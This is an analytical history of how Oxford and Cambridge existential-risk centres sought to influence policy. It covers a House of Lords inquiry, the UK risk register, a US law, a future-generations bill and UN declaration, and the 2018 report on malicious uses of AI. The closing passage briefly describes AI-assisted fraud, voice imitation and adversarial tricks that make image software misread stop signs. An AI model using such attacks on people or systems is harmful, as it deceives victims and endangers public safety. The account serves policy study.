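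The two sides also measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Reports for foreign ministries and forecasts for health officials count for little by the faculty's standard. A philosophy faculty also has no particular reason to be able to hire programmers at a week's notice, but when recruitment takes a year, new staff will arrive too late to help with most emergencies.

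But other university centres with similar aims have outlasted Bostrom's institute. They include CSER in Cambridge and the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same Oxford faculty and looked more like a conventional academic department. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory on AI and human flourishing, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, so the university evidently welcomed the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute was unusual in that it depended so heavily on Bostrom, who disliked administration, and did so little to keep the goodwill of its hosts.

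Independence also has a drawback, because a university can suspend and investigate a director, however clumsily, while a small non-profit run by its founder may find that much harder. Officials who take advice on catastrophic risks have an interest in someone being able to do it. Sandberg recommends that any successor shield its researchers from bureaucracy without neglecting the politics of the host institution. Bostrom provided that shield for about fifteen years but, by Sandberg's own account, the institute never put enough effort into university politics.

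## How extreme risks were put to a House of Lords inquiry

In January 2021 CSER, the Cambridge centre, sent written evidence to a House of Lords committee that was examining how Britain plans for disasters. The committee published its report that December, and the government replied in March 2022. Most of the documents are public, so readers can compare what the researchers asked for with what the committee recommended. The documents also show how people who study human extinction write for people who plan for floods, blackouts and flu outbreaks.

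### The inquiry and the official list of risks

The Lords set up the committee in October 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to study planning for "disruptive national hazards". Its chair, Lord Arbuthnot, wrote in a PoliticsHome article, *Covid is a harsh reminder that we must start planning*, that a central question was how to make the UK as resilient as possible to extreme risks and emergencies. The twelve members therefore had a national brief, which did not include the long-term future of humanity.

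They focused largely on the National Security Risk Assessment, a confidential document that lists the most serious dangers to the country, and on its public version, the National Risk Register. The 2019 assessment covered about 130 risks. For each one, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which lies between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then score the risk's impact and its likelihood over the next two years, each from one to five. Each extra point on either scale represents a tenfold increase.

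This method handles rare catastrophes badly. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year has about a 0.2 per cent chance of happening within two years, which looks negligible beside the chance of a serious flood. Over a century, the chance is almost 10 per cent. The impact scale also stops at five, so an event that ended civilisation could score no higher than any other disaster in the top band.

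The pandemic had just exposed the limits of the official risk assessment. Opening the House of Lords (2023) debate on the finished report, Lord Arbuthnot recalled that the official in charge of the assessment had told the committee that other governments saw it as a gold standard. The same system had suggested that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people in Britain. By the debate in January 2023, some 211,000 had died. Having seen that failure, members were ready to hear that the official method missed things, which helped CSER and other critics.

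### What CSER told the committee

Avin and colleagues organised their evidence around six of the committee's questions. They used the committee's term "extreme risk" only for global catastrophic and existential risks, not for floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks, which happen more regularly and are easier to assess.

The researchers reported two thresholds for a global catastrophe from the academic literature, a higher one of at least 10 per cent of humanity dead and a lower one of more than 10 million deaths. In a footnote they put the world's COVID-19 deaths at just over 2 million, or 0.025 per cent of the population. That was about a fifth of the lower threshold and a four-hundredth of the higher one. They still used the pandemic to make the subject real to their readers. Until recently, they wrote, only experts had worried about a pandemic, and the climatic effects of a nuclear war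 might now seem as remote as a pandemic had seemed before 2020.

They then offered a way to break any such risk into parts. An analyst first asks which critical system the threat would damage, meaning a system on which human survival in its present form depends, then how the damage could spread around the world and why people might fail to prevent or contain it. A new disease, for example, attacks some vital part of the body, travels through transport networks and human contact, and becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it in time. A government can intervene at any of these points without knowing in advance which germ will appear.

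In their evidence, Avin and colleagues named nuclear and biological weapons, climate change and pandemics as plausible causes of a global catastrophe, and mentioned asteroids and new technologies. But they called it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards. An earthquake, for example, threatens a country mainly if its infrastructure cannot withstand the shaking. On climate change, they preferred to ask how heat stress and rising seas would each combine with food shortages, wars or attempts to engineer the climate, and saw little use in debating whether either would be extreme enough on its own. They also linked extreme risk to global justice, because inequality can make societies more vulnerable and because the people who suffer most from a hazard may have done little to cause it.

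The researchers bring up AI repeatedly. They discuss its malicious use, its place in weapons, competition that may push people to deploy unsafe technology, and the auditing of developers. They also suggest that AI could help in a crisis if ethical reviewers could work faster. They do not mention machines that pursue their own goals or escape human control, the danger that had made Bostrom's *Superintelligence* famous. Their most specific request on AI is that Britain take an early lead in seeking international bans and arms-control agreements on its military use, especially where it involves nuclear weapons.

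The other requests vary in precision. Officials could act fairly directly on the call for regular, transparent foresight exercises that cut across risk areas, or on the proposal to assess risks at the earliest stage of developing and buying defence technology. The researchers also wanted investment in systems that matter in many different disasters, such as power and food. They were less specific when they asked the committee to "consider" how British policy could fit into a many-layered system of global governance, or how institutions could stay flexible as risks change. Officials who agreed with those requests would still have to work out what to do.

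### The missing future

CSER's evidence leaves out Bostrom's argument from the vast number of people who might live if humanity survives. It contains no estimate of future population, no calculation of expected value and no figure for the probability of extinction. It mentions lost potential once, in a quotation of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It discusses future generations mainly as a matter of justice, alongside disempowered people alive today and the heritage of the past. Papers on why extinction would be wrong appear only in the reference list.

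The audience is an obvious explanation. A committee on national hazards did not need to settle what we owe to trillions of possible people, and an argument that depended on them would have given sceptical members an easy reason to stop reading. But the researchers may also have believed that the systemic account was better. Matthijs Maas, one of the five, had co-written a 2018 paper on how society's weaknesses turn ordinary hazards into existential ones. The text alone is not enough to tell whether they chose the systemic account to suit the committee, because they believed it, or both.

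The written evidence is open about CSER's purpose. Its opening paragraph says that the centre studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and a definition of existential risk follows on the first page. But the evidence leaves out the argument that many philosophers in the field would have put first.

### CSER's advice on wording

In July 2021, six months after the submission, the centre published *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide to dealing with policymakers by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes. It drew on a survey of nine CSER researchers, interviews with six, and a focus group of 26, as well as interviews with one science-policy broker and one policymaker, both affiliated with the centre. The guide is therefore a good record of how CSER staff thought they should work, but weaker evidence of what persuades officials,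 because nearly all of it comes from people trying to influence them.

Any experienced adviser would give much of the same advice. Researchers should avoid academic jargon, ask someone outside their discipline to check a draft, offer concrete recommendations, and say clearly when a number is only an estimate. If they want more money for one thing, they could also propose spending less on another. A revised version, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024), added that a message should fit the audience's objectives and framing of the problem, unless the purpose is to change that framing, which it called "a very tall order".

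The submission to the Lords follows some of this advice. It answers the committee's questions and connects unfamiliar dangers to the pandemic its readers were living through. It states that scholars have not agreed on where global catastrophe begins. It avoids the risk of misleading numbers mostly by giving very few, although the guide notes that officials often welcome quantitative data.

The researchers were less successful at avoiding jargon. They wrote of "universal owners", meaning investors whose holdings are so broad that they cannot escape a crisis by choosing different shares. They also used the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to make informed decisions together, which polarisation and new technologies can undermine. The submission has 56 references, many of them to the centre's own work. The researchers asked for new capacity in several areas but named nothing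 that the government should cut to pay for it.

In their guide, Rios Rojas and colleagues also list the ability to present a policy "in a palatable way" among the useful skills. Their checklist for researchers includes showing politicians that a proposal will not lose them votes, appealing to the reader's emotions, and communicating uncertainty and the weaknesses of the research. A careful researcher can be both persuasive and candid, but the two aims are harder to reconcile when a danger is remote, expensive to prevent and poorly understood.

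The guide seems to recognise the difficulty. Interviewees were asked whether they had ever left out controversial information, such as data or uncertainty, when dealing with officials, though the guide does not report their answers. It also recommends that CSER work out the difference between "science advocacy" and "lobbying" and decide when it wants to do either. This matters for the centre's standing because a committee that takes evidence from a university expects to hear what the experts think, including the parts it may not like.

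### How policymakers hear the words

Whether the milder wording was necessary depends on how officials react to stronger wording. There is little direct evidence on this, but *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) provides some. Nathan and Hyams, political scientists from the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people whose work involved the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. The others worked for companies and civil society groups.

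The interviews took place from late 2019 into 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what prevented governments from doing better. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, without testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

Many of the interviewees doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. Several thought governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019 one senior expert predicted that this would happen with pandemics, as it had with American domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Interviewees blamed rivalry between states, short budget cycles and a lack of time. One said that legislators, like single parents with three jobs, can think only about the next thing.

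But many also believed that individuals could change policy, often through wording. One interviewee said that a health ministry asking the treasury for money for "preparedness" would struggle, because budget officials have no standard definition of the word. Another said it was rarely possible to make a difference once political positions had hardened. A third had persuaded a senior aide to a member of the US Congress to slightly change the wording of a directive, and a significant sum then went to ethics research. He said the member neither understood the issue nor cared much about it.

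Nathan and Hyams reported mixed feelings among their interviewees about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". Two thought that it put powerful people off at the time. One of them said that it "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to what officials already know. The other hoped that in three to five years he could tell a general that he worked on global catastrophic and existential risk without being taken for a "doomsday prepper".

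The researchers concluded that the vocabulary of risk assessment and foresight was more likely to persuade political policymakers. They cautioned that better wording can help when officials have overlooked a problem, but is unlikely to overcome military competition or the pressure of the next election. Those obstacles require broader political support, and the blunt language of global catastrophe might work better for building it. On this view, CSER's wording suited a parliamentary committee but would not necessarily suit a campaign for the treaty on military AI that its evidence also proposed.

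The study is weak evidence on its own. The interviewers found people through trusted contacts and recommendations, so the sample may lean towards those already sympathetic to the subject, and some participants did not work directly on catastrophic threats. Nathan and Hyams say that 16 interviews cannot support general claims about policymakers. They also did not test the wording by showing different versions of a proposal to comparable groups. Only a few participants are quoted on the term, but their remarks are consistent with CSER's choice of wording.

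### What the committee took up

The House of Lords committee published its report on 3 December 2021. It defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. They could occur at global, national or regional level, and "could cause significant loss of life, loss of value", or serious harm to society. CSER had used similar wording when it wrote of "significant loss of life or value across the globe".

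The resemblance is suggestive, because "loss of value" is an unusual phrase in a document about emergency planning. But in the paragraphs before the definition, the committee cites other sources: Lord Harris, Professor Brian Collins, the Warwick Manufacturing Group, a paper from a defence think tank, and the government's advisers on adapting to climate change. The meaning is also very different, since CSER's thresholds began at ten million deaths, while the committee's definition has no number and extends to regional events. One of the report's case studies is the partial failure of a dam in Derbyshire in 2019, after which 1,500 people temporarily left their homes.

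The committee made 59 conclusions and recommendations. The table compares some of them with CSER's requests and shows who else was pressing for the same things, including the government, which had published its Integrated Review of security and foreign policy in March 2021.

| What CSER asked for | What the committee recommended | Who else supported the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Study how hazards interact and where society is vulnerable | Plan around common consequences, add chains of linked failures, and score vulnerability | Lord Harris, Collins and the Warwick group stressed systemic or cascading effects; the Integrated Review promised better tools for complex risks |
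| Make official assessments able to handle global catastrophes | Look five years ahead, and 15 years for chronic or unlikely risks | The climate advisers described slow, irreversible changes; the Integrated Review promised to re-examine the method |
| Expand foresight and horizon scanning | Use more futures techniques and systems thinking | The government was already planning a new office with a horizon-scanning role |
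| Pursue international agreements | Seek agreements and a global disease surveillance scheme | The government's own consultation on resilience had raised international partnerships |
| Lead on arms control for military AI | Nothing comparable | – |
| Assess risks early when buying defence technology | Nothing comparable | – |

The committee broadly agreed with CSER's general approach. It wanted planners to stop treating risks as separate items on a list, which is close to the central argument of Avin and colleagues. But several others had argued the same, and the government had started to move in that direction before the report came out. The committee mostly did not take up the requests that were most distinctive to CSER. None of the 59 items mentions human extinction or AI, although the committee took oral evidence on AI.

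CSER had offered the committee a scheme for classifying risks, but the members recommended one from Ortwin Renn, a German risk scholar who had given oral evidence. They wanted the national assessment to group risks by Renn's categories so that planners would consider together those that needed similar responses. This choice is the clearest test of whether CSER's ideas shaped the report more than anyone else's, because if they had, the committee would probably have adopted CSER's scheme.

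This is especially revealing because the centre was so well connected. Lord Triesman and Lord Browne both declared that they were visiting researchers at CSER, and with Lord Rees, three of the committee's twelve members had ties to it. Simon Beard of CSER, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Piers Millett of the Future of Humanity Institute all gave oral evidence. These links probably helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda, but they did not ensure that the committee would choose the centre's proposals over those of other witnesses. The committee also held two private conversations with ministers about possible changes to the confidential assessment, and CSER's ideas may have had more or less influence there than in the published text.

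The committee's main conclusion, that "generalised resilience is the right response" to unpredictable risk, shows the drawback of the broader wording. Resilience is largely the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, which makes good sense for floods, power cuts and most pandemics. But an existential catastrophe, as CSER had told the committee, allows no meaningful recovery, so any response has to come beforehand. A government that accepted the whole report could become much better at recovering from disasters while doing little to prevent the worst ones.

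Preparing for smaller disasters can also reduce the risk of extinction, because many routes to extinction probably pass through them. A country that can still feed people after a volcanic winter is less likely to collapse. CSER's three-part analysis supports this argument, since it counts failures of containment as part of the risk. The committee also wanted more spending on prevention and mentioned the danger from high-security biological laboratories. The argument is weaker for technologies that could do irreversible damage quickly. For those, the lack of recommendations on AI and military procurement mattered more than a stronger network of local emergency planners.

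The wording was probably right for this inquiry. A submission about trillions of future lives would not have fitted the committee's brief, and CSER still kept its strict definition in the text. If CSER made a mistake, it was to bury the few requests that followed specifically from existential risk among many that any resilience expert might have made. The proposal on military AI and nuclear weapons, for example, is one sentence in the middle of a numbered list.

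### The government's reply and the risk register

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with "the spirit" of the report. Governments often use such language when they accept a report's account of a problem but want to choose the solution themselves. Agreeing with the spirit of the report did not commit the Cabinet Office to any of the committee's specific and rather expensive proposals, which included an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer, annual audits of departments and a new joint committee of both Houses.

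The National Risk Register later changed in ways the committee had wanted. For the August 2023 edition, officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, though they kept the two-year period for malicious threats. They published more of the confidential assessment than before and listed AI among the country's chronic risks, which are problems that build up over time. Another edition followed in January 2025, and a separate analysis of chronic risks came out that July.

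The longer period matches the committee's recommendation, but it is hard to credit the committee with the change, let alone CSER, which had not asked for a five-year period. In the Integrated Review, nine months before the Lords reported, the government had promised to review its method, and the pandemic had given it an obvious reason to do so. The longer period helps only a little with the rarest dangers. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance has about a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring within five years, which an official with a limited budget may still ignore.

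### The American law

The United States took a more direct approach in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence legislation. The law uses the terms that CSER's evidence had grouped under "extreme risk". It defines global catastrophic risk by harm to human civilisation on a global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Unlike Bostrom's definition, which CSER had quoted to the Lords, the law does not mention the loss of humanity's potential.

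The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks, with expert estimates for the next 30 years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the assessment in October 2024. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. The British register, by contrast, lists a few risks of this size among dozens of smaller ones, all assessed by their possible effects on the UK.

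The Act weakens the case for always softening the language, since legislators in a major country voted for a text containing the phrase "existential risk". But the text was part of a very large defence bill, and few of them can have given the phrase much thought. It may have passed, much like the change of wording that the interviewee described to Nathan and Hyams, because a few interested people looked after the text and nobody else had a reason to object. The law also requires officials only to assess the risks and plan for them. It does not ban a weapon, restrict a technology or set a limit on the risk a government may accept.

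## Future generations in the UK Parliament and at the United Nations

CSER's evidence to the Lords was mostly about how officials assess dangers. Some Cambridge students had already tried to change Parliament so that someone there would represent people not yet born. They proposed a cross-party group in an academic article and set it up before the article appeared in print. The group went on to back a bill that passed the House of Lords in 2022. The United Nations took up a similar idea, and in 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. These efforts have had more effect on how politicians talk about the long term than on what governments are required to do.

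### The article and its six models

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024) reprints an article that Jones, O'Brien and Ryan published in the journal *Futures* in 2018. They shared Bostrom's view that protection against catastrophe is a global public good, and added that many of the people who would benefit do not exist yet and so cannot vote. Politicians therefore have little reason to pay for it. Jones and colleagues assumed that society cares about the interests of future people and left the philosophical case to others.

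They compared six institutions meant to counter this bias and judged them by their influence on decisions, contribution to public debate and how long they lasted.

| Institution | Years | What it could do | Its record when they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Advise parliament and study topics of its choice | The longest-lived; governments tended to adopt its responses to their reports |
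| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Propose bills and, in effect, block them | Parliament never appointed a second commissioner |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Hold events and publish studies | More than 100 events in five years, with little sign of their effect on policy |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigate complaints, go to court, call for a halt to environmental damage | A new constitution merged the post with others and cut its powers |
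| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Study risks and train civil servants from inside the Prime Minister's Office | Secure, in a country that one party had governed for half a century |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Review public bodies and make recommendations to them | Too new to judge |

Israel and Hungary created the strongest institutions for future generations, and both lost them within about five years. Members of Israel's parliament complained that the country's commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Jones and colleagues concluded that a British institution should start without substantive powers.

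Six cases is a small sample, and British history complicates the lesson. The Sustainable Development Commission could only analyse and advise, yet the government abolished it in 2010. Wales gave its commissioner a firmer legal position and still appointed a successor when the first one left in 2023. Continued support from the party in power may matter more than the institution's strength.

An All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It cannot amend a bill or make a minister answer a question, but about ten parliamentarians can start one, and it gives charities and researchers a way to meet legislators. Jones and colleagues recommended an APPG as a step towards a formal joint committee of both Houses, which would check every government bill for its effects on future generations, much as an existing committee does for human rights. They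 also wanted each government bill to include a description of its long-term risks, and any new institution to have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology.

They rejected a proposal to let randomly chosen citizens veto laws, because veto powers had not lasted elsewhere. They admitted that their own proposals might be too weak to protect future generations, but thought a small step was better than none.

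### From Cambridge to Westminster

The group registered with Parliament in October 2017. Hilton (2021), in *A little bit of funding goes a long way*, names its founders as two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, but the University of Cambridge's submission to the national research assessment credits CSER researchers with creating it. Rios Rojas and colleagues at CSER call the group a student initiative that the centre advised. The centre helped the students find sympathetic parliamentarians and people who had started such groups before, and it hosted the secretariat in the first year. Jones was also a CSER research affiliate at the time, so Hilton's and the university's accounts are both defensible, though the university's leaves out the students' initiative.

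The students and CSER carried out the article's recommendation themselves, without needing anyone in government to agree. This shows that they could organise, but whether they influenced policy depends on what the group then did.

Students and volunteers ran the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations until March 2019. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, then took over most of the work with Caroline Baylon, who had a background in defence and foresight. They had about £30,000 in initial funding. Natasha Brian joined them in 2020. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, Brian and Hilton (2021) put the cost of the 13 months to June 2021 at £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. The members' list grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 108 in June 2021. Most of the money came from funders close to effective altruism. According to the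 EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $250,000 by June 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds over $60,000.

Brian and Hilton wrote that the APPG was not a lobby group, because it offered non-partisan support to any parliamentarian who cared about the future. But by their own rough estimate, campaigns took up 35 per cent of staff time, more than research or events. Staff drafted speaking notes for MPs, helped them apply for debates and organised letters to ministers. Much of this is ordinary work for an APPG, but it goes well beyond reporting research findings, as a university centre does.

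### What the group produced

Early on, the APPG held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, with CSER researchers among the speakers. In late 2019 it began an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking, which heard from former heads of the Civil Service, former ministers and the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton. The inquiry's report reached a nearly final draft, but the group had not published it by December 2025.

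Hilton and Baylon, research affiliates of CSER, wrote a paper on risk management that drew partly on evidence from current and former civil servants. They launched it in February 2021 before more than 32 parliamentarians and several senior officials. In it they asked the government to look at some risks over longer periods and to rely less on the "reasonable worst-case scenario". Officials later adopted a five-year period for some risks in the National Risk Register, and CSER has a somewhat better claim to have influenced that change through this paper than through its evidence to the Lords. But the government promised to review its method just a month after the launch, and such promises usually take longer to prepare. The paper could have mattered only if officials had seen its arguments earlier, which is possible, since some of them had contributed to it.

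Hilton went back over the results four years later, posting under a screen name, as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. His earlier reports had claimed three main successes:

- the creation of the House of Lords committee on risk planning, which the Lords confirmed in April 2020
- the government's promise in March 2021 to review how it assesses risks
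- the Scottish Government's plan, announced in May 2021, for a future generations commissioner.

Hilton now rated the importance of the British changes as medium instead of high. He gave the group half the credit for the outside work behind them, partly because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others had pressed officials to adopt the recommendations. In Scotland, the group had helped an MP draft a resolution that her party's conference passed. A public consultation in 2023 produced mixed views on a commissioner, and by December 2025 Hilton thought it somewhat unlikely that Scotland would get one. He lowered the group's share of the credit there from 95 per cent to 45.

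These percentages are one participant's judgement, and outsiders cannot check them. Still, an organisation's former staff rarely mark down their own results, and the revision makes the remaining claims more believable. The most important claim, about the Lords committee, fits the dates, but the pandemic was under way by April 2020, and Lord Rees, who had his own influence in the House, was also supporting the group's secretariat. Hilton himself put the chance that the British changes would not have happened without the group at only 67 per cent.

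By 2023 Baylon was running the secretariat alone, and its work shifted towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. In early 2024 she went to the United States because of a family emergency. There was no money to hire cover, and in March the group lost its registration. Jones and colleagues had worried that politicians would abolish an institution with too much power, but their own group had almost none and lapsed because one person was unavailable. Baylon started to rebuild it in mid-2025, and it registered again and resumed its events that November. In December 2025 it held a joint event with a foresight group in Ukraine's parliament.

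### Lord Bird's bill

Lord Bird, a co-founder of *The Big Issue*, the magazine sold by homeless people, became the group's co-chair in February 2019. Eight months later he introduced a bill on the wellbeing of future generations. It was a private member's bill because he was an independent peer without government backing. Brian and Hilton note that such bills are mostly campaigning devices and rarely become law.

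The version that went furthest would have imposed real duties. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) lists its main provisions:

- a public consultation to inform a set of national wellbeing goals
- a duty on public bodies to meet wellbeing objectives, publish assessments of their effects on future generations and account for spending on prevention
- a report on futures and forecasting
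- a UK Commission for Future Generations
- a minister in every department with a duty to promote the interests of future generations
- a wider remit for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal watchdog, to consider wellbeing and future generations
- a joint parliamentary committee on future generations.

Supporters of the bill revised it to try to make it acceptable. The January 2020 version would also have required companies to consider how their activities affect the country's wellbeing (UK Parliament, 2020). In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. The APPG's staff then helped to redesign it for a Parliament with a large Conservative majority, and the long title of the next version does not mention the provision on companies. A commission also replaced the single commissioner.

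The general election of December 2019 ended the first attempt, and the pandemic held up the second. The third came top of the Lords ballot for private members' bills in May 2021, which gave it priority. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Bird contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, peers debated the bill at second reading on 25 June, dispensed with the committee stage on 10 November and passed it at third reading on 4 February 2022. Thirty-six members spoke at second reading, most of them in favour. The bill reached the Commons on 8 February, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it, but it never completed its second reading there and fell when the parliamentary session ended that spring. Lord Bird introduced it again in the Lords in July 2022. No version has become law.

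The bill failed for lack of parliamentary time, as Rios Rojas and colleagues say, but also for lack of government support. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and can find time for a private member's bill it likes, and it had already refused to support the earlier draft. When the APPG organised a letter to the Attorney General about the rights of future generations, his office replied with concerns about the bill and suggested that existing arrangements were enough. At third reading Lord Bird said that some departments were very much in favour while others would find the bill difficult. In January 2021 his supporters got 66 MPs from eight parties to meet briefly with young campaigners, which was good publicity, but the bill still lacked a minister willing to take it on.

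### Cambridge or Wales?

According to the University of Cambridge, Lord Bird confirmed that his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist without CSER's work. He visited the centre on 1 March 2019 to discuss both, and its researchers advised on the drafting. The first version of the bill followed in October, which is consistent with Cambridge's account.

Lord Bird gave Parliament a different account. In the debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), he said that the bill "started very much as an imitation" of the Welsh Act of 2015. He said his own interest came from wanting to prevent poverty. He thanked the APPG and a steering committee but did not mention CSER. His magazine also described the proposals as inspired by Wales.

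On 11 April 2017, before the APPG existed, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) and two university centres held a debate on whether Britain needed a commissioner for future generations. FDSD's *Giving Tomorrow's Citizens A Voice Today* (2017) records support for such an institution. *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, published by CUSP, one of the two centres, also proposes a UK-wide commissioner on the Welsh model.

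The bill resembles the Welsh Act more closely than it does the article by Jones and colleagues. The Act supplies the bill's overall design of national goals, objectives for public bodies and a commissioner to oversee them. It covers the same four kinds of wellbeing (environmental, social, economic and cultural) and also requires ministers to report on future trends. Jones and colleagues described the Welsh model but did not recommend copying it, because they thought it was too early for strong powers. They called for an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, which the bill's long title does not mention.

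The joint committee is the part of the bill most likely to have come from Cambridge. Jones and colleagues had proposed one by name, and the bill included it from the first version in 2019. It could not have come from the Welsh Act, because the Welsh parliament has only one chamber. The APPG's concern with catastrophe also shows in how MPs presented the bill. In May 2021 the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse, using some words that the APPG's staff had drafted, told the Commons that the bill would require a national risk assessment after every general election, looking 25 years ahead.

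Lord Bird's two statements can both be true. When judging impact, Hilton distinguishes an organisation's share of the work from the chance that the change would have failed without it. If ten groups each complete a necessary step, each can say that the change would not have happened without it, though each did only part of the work. CSER and the students may have given Lord Bird the group, the contacts and the encouragement to begin, but most of what he put in the bill came from Wales. The university's wording is misleading because it mentions only what CSER and the students contributed, and a reader who had not heard of the Welsh Act would take the bill for a Cambridge idea.

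### The United Nations

The UN was interested in future generations long before the centres were. Its Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997. In 2013 a report by the Secretary-General discussed creating a high commissioner for future generations.

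In September 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of recommendations that member states had requested the year before. He proposed a declaration on future generations, a special envoy to speak for them, a laboratory for studying the future, and a new role for the UN's Trusteeship Council, which has had no territories to oversee since 1994. He also wanted the UN to get better at identifying extreme, catastrophic and existential risks.

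Toby Ord gave the Secretary-General's office the advice that Sandberg mentions, and contributed an essay on existential risks to the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report* of 2020. In 2023 he and three co-authors published a paper with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on what a declaration should contain. These contributions show that Ord had access most academics lack, at a useful moment, but not that the UN took any particular sentence or proposal from him. The UN's own history could account for most of what Guterres proposed about representation.

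Jamaica and the Netherlands led member states' negotiations on the Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Pact warns near its beginning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". This is weak evidence of the centres' influence, even though the wording resembles that of papers from Oxford or Cambridge, because small island states had long called climate change an existential threat.

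In the Declaration, governments promise to take the long term into account, make more use of foresight and coordinate better across departments. None of this is legally binding, and the Declaration gives no institution the power to object when a government ignores it. It mentions the proposed envoy without creating the post, and leaves the Trusteeship Council unchanged. The bill that failed in the Commons would have gone much further by placing legal duties on named public bodies.

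Some months before the vote, Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, had called such promises unfulfilled and asked how governments could turn concern for future generations into decisions. The Declaration leaves most of the answer to each country. In 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent, which made it a bad time to ask for new offices. The General Assembly is scheduled to review the Declaration at a high-level meeting during the session that opens in September 2028.

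## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

In February 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and twelve other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. It covered about the next five years and hardly touched on the survival of humanity. A House of Lords committee and an American security programme cited it. Cambridge also credits the report with changing the behaviour of OpenAI, which delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. This claim is easier to test than most because OpenAI publicly explained its decision at the time.

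### The Oxford workshop

Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Their two centres organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Participants included AI researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as computer security experts, lawyers and drone specialists. They met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

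The first day began with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, followed by group discussions of threats and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all attendees and other experts. Cambridge presents the report as a product of structured expert elicitation, a term that implies controls for bias, but Brundage and colleagues describe a discussion and a vote without such controls.

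The report has 26 authors. Seven listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, four listed CSER and three listed OpenAI. Others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Endgame, a security company. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the work. This mixture gave the report credibility with readers who had never heard of existential risk. It also limited what the authors could agree on, and they acknowledged that many disagreements remained.

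### How AI changes an attack

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only deliberate harm. They left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, although they called such threats real and urgent. They divided the rest into three domains:

- digital security, which covers attacks on computer systems
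- physical security, which covers attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones
- political security, which covers surveillance, propaganda and deception.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would expand existing threats in digital, physical and political security, mainly because software is cheap to copy and run. Its main example is email fraud. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people, or study one person and write something that person is likely to believe. The tailored message works better but takes skilled labour. If it costs £40 of a fraudster's time and one recipient in twenty falls for it, each success costs £800, so only fairly wealthy people are worth targeting. If software can write an equally convincing message for 10p, each success costs £2 and almost anyone is worth targeting.

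AI also introduces new threats, because it can do things that people cannot. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to deceive his family, but speech software was already learning to do so in 2018. AI systems also have their own weaknesses. Researchers had found that a computer could misread a picture of a stop sign after changes that no human driver would notice. If thousands of cars run the same software, one such trick could work on all of them.

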